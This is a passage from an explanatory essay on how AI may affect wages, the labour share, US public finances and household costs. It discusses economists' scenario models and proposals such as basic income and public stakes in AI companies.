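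Typical Americans have also become richer by a broader measure. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that median personal income after inflation is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago. Part of that rise reflects women working more hours, so it is consistent with the much slower growth in hourly pay.

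### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The model by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, estimates how AI could affect pay by the start of 2030. It divides American workers into two groups. Office, sales, management and professional workers hold 62 percent of jobs, and theirs are the only tasks AI affects. Everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, does work that AI can't yet do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that AI does not improve limit the gains from the tasks it does improve.

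1. AI makes some office tasks cheaper. By Hulten's theorem, the total saving depends on how much work people do with AI and how much it saves on each task.
2. When AI does a task without a worker, the wages for that task become income for the owners of the machines. New tasks for people may replace some of them.
3. Firms want more machines, but investors cannot supply them at once. Each 1 percent rise in what a machine earns brings forth 3 percent more capital, so owners earn unusually high returns for a while.
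4. Pay for office work falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. They look for other jobs, but searching outside their old field is much less effective than searching within it.

The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI spreads and how much of the work it takes over.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
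| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of those tasks that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The next table gives the results. Percentages with a plus or minus sign show the difference in 2030 from an economy without AI, where unemployment would be 3.8 percent and the labour share 60 percent.

| Results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
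|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Office and professional wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital owners' income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the labour share drops about four points in four years, nearly as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario resembles the earlier example with a labour share of 50 percent, because workers receive 45.2 percent of an economy 32.4 percent larger:

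0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60

Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Total pay for office and professional work is 31 percent lower, and workers in other jobs gain nearly as much as office workers lose. To restore the office workers' income, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to them, close to what it spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. After that transfer, everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off.

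Unemployment is a poor measure of the harm in this model. In the extreme scenario, if office wages adjusted immediately, only 2.6 percent of office workers would be unemployed, but office wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, 24 percent of office workers would be unemployed, and those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all tasks with AI in mid-2026. The extreme scenario requires that share to grow roughly 20-fold in three and a half years, and it requires AI to be capable of half of all the work in the economy. In Clearer Thinking's *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* (2026), a podcast interview, Korinek said that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, depending on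 the measure. Both figures can be right because many other jobs include some cognitive tasks, but AI would then have to take over parts of many jobs that also need a person to be physically present.

The public's expectations are closer to the middle scenario. The institute surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, its use at work and how long replaced workers would take to find new jobs. When the researchers put each person's answers into the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time.

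Several simplifications make the scenarios understate the harm to workers. The model includes no financial crisis and no slump in demand like the one Citrini Research imagined. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage on the first day. Robots also don't improve quickly in the model, and faster progress could take away the large wage gains of people who work outside offices. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which could increase both growth and disruption.

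The paper states that the views are its authors' own, but one author, McCrory, is Anthropic's head of economics, and Korinek sits on the company's Economic Advisory Council. The equations and assumptions are public, so other economists can more easily check whether different ones would change the results.

### Why wages usually catch up

The supply of capital is one choice that does change them. Competition divides any efficiency gain between workers and owners:

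labour share × rise in wages + capital share × rise in the return per machine ≈ efficiency gain

Suppose AI makes an economy 3 percent more efficient, and workers receive 60 percent of income while machine owners receive 40 percent. If the return on each machine stays the same, wages must rise by 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 percent. If machines are scarce and the return on each rises by 4.5 percent, owners receive 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 points of the gain. That leaves 1.2 points for workers, so wages rise by only 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 percent.

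In the long run, high returns attract investment. Companies build data centres and robots until the extra return disappears and a new one earns no more than an ordinary investment. The whole efficiency gain then goes to wages. This is the standard reason for expecting workers to benefit from technology eventually, and Allen explains the end of Engels' pause in much the same way.

The next table shows how much this matters in the extreme scenario. The first column assumes capital rises only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in what a machine earns, and the last assumes investors supply any amount at the normal return.

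| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Slower supply | Main version | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +21% | +32% | +43% |
| Average wage | −9% | +10% | +30% |
| Labour share | 41% | 45% | 49% |

Wages can therefore rise a lot while workers' share of income falls. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly high figure for the main version because companies can build data centres in a year or two with money from around the world. Five years of saving at historical rates would imply a lower figure and lower wages.

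The outcome is worst when investment is slow and AI replaces many people but saves little. In one such case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Restoring the income of office workers would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

### When machines can do every task

Building more machines raises wages only while some necessary work still requires people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens as machines become able to do that work too. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people do. Their model ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over more complex ones over time.

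Wages can keep growing if there is always a harder task left for people, because automation then never finishes. But if human work has a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh put full automation 20 years away in one scenario and 5 years away in another, based on a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that in the slower scenario, wages rise at first and collapse before full automation. Wages can also fall without full automation if machines take over tasks too quickly.

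A maximum seems plausible, since the human brain has limited capacity. This limit would matter less if people kept paying for work because a human does it, as they do with athletes. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could raise wages substantially but would make the economy give up a growing share of its potential output.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calculates where wages would settle. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing that can do the same work, but competition also keeps wages from staying far below that cost. If the computing that can do a bookkeeper's work costs $40,000 a year, an employer who hires a bookkeeper for less frees $40,000 worth of computing for other uses, so employers bid the wage up to about that amount. In Restrepo's model, computing never becomes worthless, because its owners can expand every essential task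 together, so more computing always produces more output.

Once computing can do everything essential, people and machines add to output separately, like the robots and workers in the warehouse:

output = value of one unit of computing × (computing available + computing needed to replace all workers)

Suppose workers earn 100 units a year in total, equal to the output of the computing needed to replace them all. If existing computers also produce 100, workers receive half of all income. If the computers' output grows to 10,000, workers still earn 100, but that is only about 1 percent of income. The labour share therefore approaches zero as computing grows, without wages falling.

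People might still do some work in this economy, such as live performance or hospitality. Restrepo calls this work supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. Pay for it can't rise without limit either, because at a high enough wage employers would use computing instead.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce things the old way. They would earn the old wages there, so in a competitive economy their total wages outside it cannot be lower. Individual workers can still earn less than before, and wages may fall suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task in an occupation.

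Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They point out that Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computing, so workers could end up worse off than today even if he is right. They add that materials such as rare earths could limit growth. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources weaken his argument, because people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He replies that AI would also help expand the supply of both, and that the combined income from labour and land would still rise. That would help landowners, but tenants would face higher rents without any income from land.

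They add that the transition could be slow, citing research on computer vision in which people stay cheaper than AI at many tasks for decades, even if AI's cost halves every year. That is less reassuring now that Epoch AI reports prices falling 13-fold a year. Still, Restrepo cites estimates that human brains together have at least thousands of times as much computing power as all the world's computers, so his end point could be far away unless AI software needs much less computing than a brain does. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

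### What happens to public finances

Governments could tax the growth and pay some of the revenue to people whose wages lag. Without new laws, the amount governments collect depends on who receives the extra income. Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios for the United States over thirty years. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. In the table, "top fifth" means the fifth of people with the highest incomes.

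| | Everyone gains | Top fifth gains | Top fifth gains, jobs lost | Owners in top fifth gain, many jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Reduction in workers | none | none | 2% | 6% |
| Extra GDP after 30 years | 16% | 16% | 16% | 35% |
| Debt after 30 years | 136% of GDP | 126% | 126% | 126% |

The second and third scenarios have the same output, but in the third about 3 million fewer people have jobs at any given time. Dynan and colleagues assume that people who keep their jobs make up for the lost work by working longer hours or becoming more skilled. They also assume the same path for debt instead of estimating it separately, though debt in the third scenario would be somewhat higher because people without work need more benefits. Someone who looked only at GDP and federal debt could hardly tell the two scenarios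 apart.

Government debt is lower when only the top fifth gains than when growth is shared more widely, as long as the income still comes partly from work, because the American tax system takes a larger share of high incomes. Federal taxes average 25.9 percent of income for the top fifth and 20.6 percent for all households.

In the fourth scenario, growth speeds up twice as much but debt falls no further, because all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15 percent of this income in tax, after allowing for tax evasion and for capital gains that owners never pay tax on. If the top fifth received the same income partly as wages, debt would fall by 94 points instead of 49.

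Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be at least partly illusory. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices but not with wages. But Congress has kept spending outside Social Security and the major health programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades, so that spending may keep pace with the economy after all.

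The Budget Lab at Yale looks only as far as 2035 but includes the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs. Its researchers used a forecast, taken from a survey of economists, that productivity will grow 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios reports the results in *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

| Scenario | Federal debt in 2035, percent of GDP |
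|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100.3 |
| Surge with fewer people in work, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| The same, with $42,000 a year each | 112 |

Job losses and generous support for displaced workers offset about two-thirds of the improvement in debt. According to Fortune (2026), the same research means that AI could completely reverse the rise in debt only if the government did not support these workers. But even if each displaced worker received $42,000 a year, debt would be lower than without the surge. In later modelling, the Budget Lab found that the benefit would be smaller than people might expect because income would shift from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

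A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, finds that GDP growth affects deficits far more than any other variable. According to Fortune (2026), labour force participation falls by 3 percent in the paper's disruptive scenarios, or about 6 million people by 2036. Fast growth could therefore improve the budget even as millions of people leave the workforce.

Paying everyone a basic income would cost much more than supporting displaced workers. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year per person would cost over $5 trillion, or about a sixth of current GDP. In their fourth scenario the economy eventually becomes 35 percent larger, enough to afford such payments, but at a tax rate of 15 percent the government would collect only about 5 of those 35 points, less than a third of what it would need. It could raise taxes on capital, though some investment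 would then move abroad unless other countries did the same. It could also create a public investment fund like the one Imas favours, which a later government might find harder to reverse than a tax.

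## What cheaper goods and services can and cannot provide

People can also gain from AI without a pay rise if it makes what they buy cheaper. At the White House in September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promised an "age of abundance" in which everyone would have better medical care than he has now. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job", according to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026).

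Abundance can mean low prices for many goods, a high average income, or secure access for everyone to what they need. Musk was talking about what AI could produce, while the reporter was talking about who would get it. A country can have one kind of abundance without the others. Mobile phones became cheap in many countries where most people stayed poor. The United States is rich and spent $14,775 per person on health care in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable countries, but 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance at any time last year. Britain introduced free health care for everyone in 1948, while it was still rationing food.

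### What GDP misses

Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully reflect how much better off AI makes people. Suppose a family pays a tax adviser $300 a year, then gets equally good help from a free chatbot and spends the $300 on restaurant meals. The family still has its tax help and now has the meals too. But total spending has not changed, and statisticians usually treat the chatbot as a new product rather than as tax advice whose price fell to zero, so real GDP stays the same.

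Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If AI helps a doctor make fewer wrong diagnoses at the same price, the statistics may show only the same number of appointments. GDP also leaves out work that people do for themselves, so it includes a tutor's fee but not the evening a parent spends teaching the same lesson with help from AI. This omission can also make growth look too high. When a family that used to cook starts buying its dinners from a robot kitchen, GDP rises by the difference between the price of the meals and what the family used to spend on groceries, even though the family already had dinners cooked at home.

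GDP growth also overstates the gains for people whose income falls while total income rises. They could still be better off if the prices of what they buy fell by a larger percentage than their income.

### Which parts of a household budget could become cheap

The table shows a hypothetical household that spends $5,000 a month. The price falls are guesses for a decade in which AI becomes very good at office work but robots remain uncommon.

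| Item | Monthly cost | Price fall | Saving | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,500 | 0% | $0 | Land in places where people want to live |
| Energy and water | $300 | 0% | $0 | Power plants and grid connections |
| Transport | $800 | 10% | $80 | Vehicles, fuel and road space |
| Food | $700 | 10% | $70 | Farmland, and people to cook and serve |
| Health care | $500 | 20% | $100 | Nurses, hospital beds and new drugs |
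| Child care and education | $400 | 25% | $100 | Adults to look after children |
| Clothes, furniture and other goods | $400 | 10% | $40 | Materials and factories |
| Software, phone and entertainment | $300 | 70% | $210 | Networks and live events |
| Tax, legal and other advice | $100 | 80% | $80 | People who take legal responsibility |
| Total | $5,000 | 13.6% | $680 | |

The household gains a lot if its income stays the same, but it ends up poorer if AI also cuts its income by more than 13.6 percent. Even if software and advice were free, the household would save only $400 a month, because it spends most of its money on other things.

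Land is the hardest thing to make cheap. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman imagined solar-powered robots building a house from local materials for little more than the cost of renting the robots, but his example assumes the family already owns the land. In the most popular cities, land is a large part of the cost of a home, and people who get rich from AI may bid the price up further. A 20 percent rise in rent would cost the household in the table $300 a month, nearly half of what it saves elsewhere. Cities can fit more homes on the same land by allowing taller buildings, but that depends more on voters and planning rules than on AI.

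Energy may be scarce only temporarily. Data centres compete with households for electricity while utilities spend years building new plants and power lines, but prices could fall once these are built. Status goods will always be scarce, since only a tenth of a city's families can live in its most desirable tenth of homes, however rich they all become.

AI could make some teaching and care tasks very cheap, such as explaining algebra or answering a medical question at night. It can't yet supervise toddlers or help a patient out of bed, and Baumol's cost disease would push up the price of that work.

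### Whether people will keep paying for people

Imas expects human attention to stay valuable even if machines can do everything. In his newsletter, Ghosts of Electricity, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people buy partly because a person provides them. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making to cut costs, then decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per store.

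Imas also has experimental evidence. In a study with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In a study with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent, but of AI-made prints by only 21 percent. Imas thinks people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce.

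These experiments are good evidence about art and luxury goods but weaker evidence about nursing and teaching, where most people want quality rather than exclusivity. But household spending does fit his argument. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

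The economist Philip Trammell objects that, since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their income than the poor on human-made goods. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept giving them new things to buy, and he expects AI to speed up such invention.

People may also come to accept machines where they now want a person. Most bank customers stopped visiting tellers once an app was good enough, and cinema audiences quickly accepted recorded soundtracks in place of live musicians. Someone who insists on a human therapist today is comparing therapists with today's AI and might accept a better one, and a child who learns from an AI tutor from the age of five may never miss having a human one.

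Imas accepts that workers' share of income may shrink and argues only that it will not fall to zero. Even then, the high wages that make human care a good job also make it expensive for patients, so people with low incomes might have excellent software but very little human attention.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected technology to make most work unnecessary. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a slump, Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. He warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but thought it would be temporary. He expected that people would eventually share the remaining work,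 perhaps in a 15-hour week, mostly because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* describes Keynes's prediction as far off the mark, but he was right about income. Average income is now about six times its 1930 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. He was wrong about working hours, since employed Americans still average about 35 a week.

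Keynes expected people to stop working so hard once they had met the needs they feel whatever their neighbours have, such as food. But he recognised that the desire to be better off than others may never be satisfied. Inventors also created new things to want, such as antibiotics and air conditioning. Time off now costs more in lost pay too, because a worker who earns six times as much gives up six times as much by going home an hour early.

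Many people also did not receive the average gain, because typical American pay has lagged behind productivity since the 1970s. Others have taken their leisure by starting work later in life than people did in 1930 and often spending two decades in retirement. Government and unions also affect working hours. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, partly because they have longer holidays and more of them work part-time.

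Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week assumes that 15 hours of work will pay for a good life. If AI lowered wages, many people would want to work more hours, and a short week would be a sign that they could not find enough work.

People can enjoy abundance without a job, as many pensioners do. But pensioners have a legal right to an income, and most younger people have no comparable right. In the United States, many people also get their health insurance through a job.

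Work also gives people a sense of contributing. In GovAI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the economist Daniel Susskind argued that people feel solidarity partly because they see one another working and paying taxes. He worried that paying everyone an income would weaken that feeling. Altman agreed, and called basic income only half of the solution.

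### Proposals for sharing the gains without wages

Several politicians and AI executives have proposed ways to pay people who no longer earn enough from work.

| Proposal | Who pays | What it assumes about growth | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's 2021 fund | Large companies and landowners | Company and land values roughly double in ten years | Owners move their wealth into things the tax misses |
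| Musk's universal high income | The US Treasury, with no tax specified | Output grows faster than the money supply | High inflation if it does not |
| Public stakes in AI companies | The companies' current shareholders | AI companies become very profitable | People's income depends on one industry |
| Cash payments from taxes | AI companies, investors or consumers | The tax base grows even if many jobs disappear | The cost, and weaker reasons to work |

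Altman's plan would tax large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, paid in shares, and private land 2.5 percent of its value, paid in cash. He estimated that within a decade this could give every American adult $13,500 a year. For 250 million adults, that would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, and to raise that much at 2.5 percent, the companies and land would have to be worth $135 trillion. Altman put their value at about $80 trillion in 2021.

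William Gale, a tax economist at Brookings, liked the idea of making everybody an owner, but warned that people would move money into gold, art and yachts to avoid the tax. Altman replied that he didn't mind leaving yachts untaxed because they don't grow in value. That is a fair answer for yachts, but not for foreign shares or companies just too small to tax.

Gale also doubted that giving people shares instead of cash would matter much at first, though he thought they would be more likely to save shares than cash. Altman thinks people who own a share of Amazon will welcome its success instead of resenting it.

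In April 2026, Musk wrote that federal checks are the best response to unemployment caused by AI. He said they would not cause inflation, because the goods produced by AI and robots will far exceed the money the government adds. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, the basic-income scholar Widerquist calls this possible but "wishful thinking". In June, Musk went further and predicted that prices could eventually fall, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

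By a rough calculation, Musk's plan would require output to grow by more than a fifth in the first year to keep prices steady, even if the basic income were only $15,000. That income would cost $5 trillion a year, and if the Treasury created the money, the money supply, now roughly $23 trillion, would grow by more than a fifth. The calculation assumes that people would spend their money as quickly as before.

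The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, says Musk's plan would bankrupt any government that tried it. A government can always create more of its own currency, so inflation is a more realistic danger than bankruptcy. The Treasury could avoid inflation by funding the plan through taxes, but Musk would then have to specify who would pay them.

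Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales give half their shares to a public fund, which his office values at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give every American about $1,000. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and many AI companies make no profit. Because the fund would own half the shares, paying it $350 billion a year would require total dividends of $700 billion, roughly what all S&P 500 companies pay now.

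Sanders points to the public funds of Norway and Alaska. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that finance those funds. Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies around the world, whereas Sanders's fund would own only AI companies. A crash in their shares would cut everyone's payments at once. The fund's board could also use its votes to block decisions that would eliminate many jobs, which might protect workers but could reduce the profits that pay for the dividends.

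Despite these problems, the idea has support from both parties and from the industry. Vice President JD Vance has said President Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI has suggested a fund that also invests outside AI, which would make it safer, but The Decoder notes that the company's paper does not explain how to finance it. Altman has since suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares. That is a tenth of what Sanders wants, so under the same payout rule it would pay about $100 per person a year.

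Cash payments are the simplest option. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Amodei suggests funding a basic income with taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces demand for workers. Gale prefers to combine basic income with a consumption tax. With a 20 percent tax and a $10,000 payment, someone who spends $30,000 a year would pay $6,000 in tax and gain a net $4,000, while someone who spends $300,000 would pay $60,000 and lose a net $50,000. The rich would pay most of the cost, though the tax would not apply to money they save.

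In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 37 percent of economists and 48 percent of the public supported a basic income. Economists expected it to lower labour force participation by 2 percentage points, or about 5.5 million people. That is a serious problem while employers need workers, but a much smaller one if AI has already eliminated the jobs. More economists, 72 percent, supported retraining, but it helps only if there are jobs to retrain for.

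All of these plans would pay Americans. At the GovAI seminar, Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution. He guessed that low-wage countries might benefit most from cheaper goods, but admitted he had not thought about it in depth. Gale expected resources to flow towards the countries that lead in AI. A garment worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to a robot could get cheap medical advice from an AI system, but she would receive nothing from an American fund.
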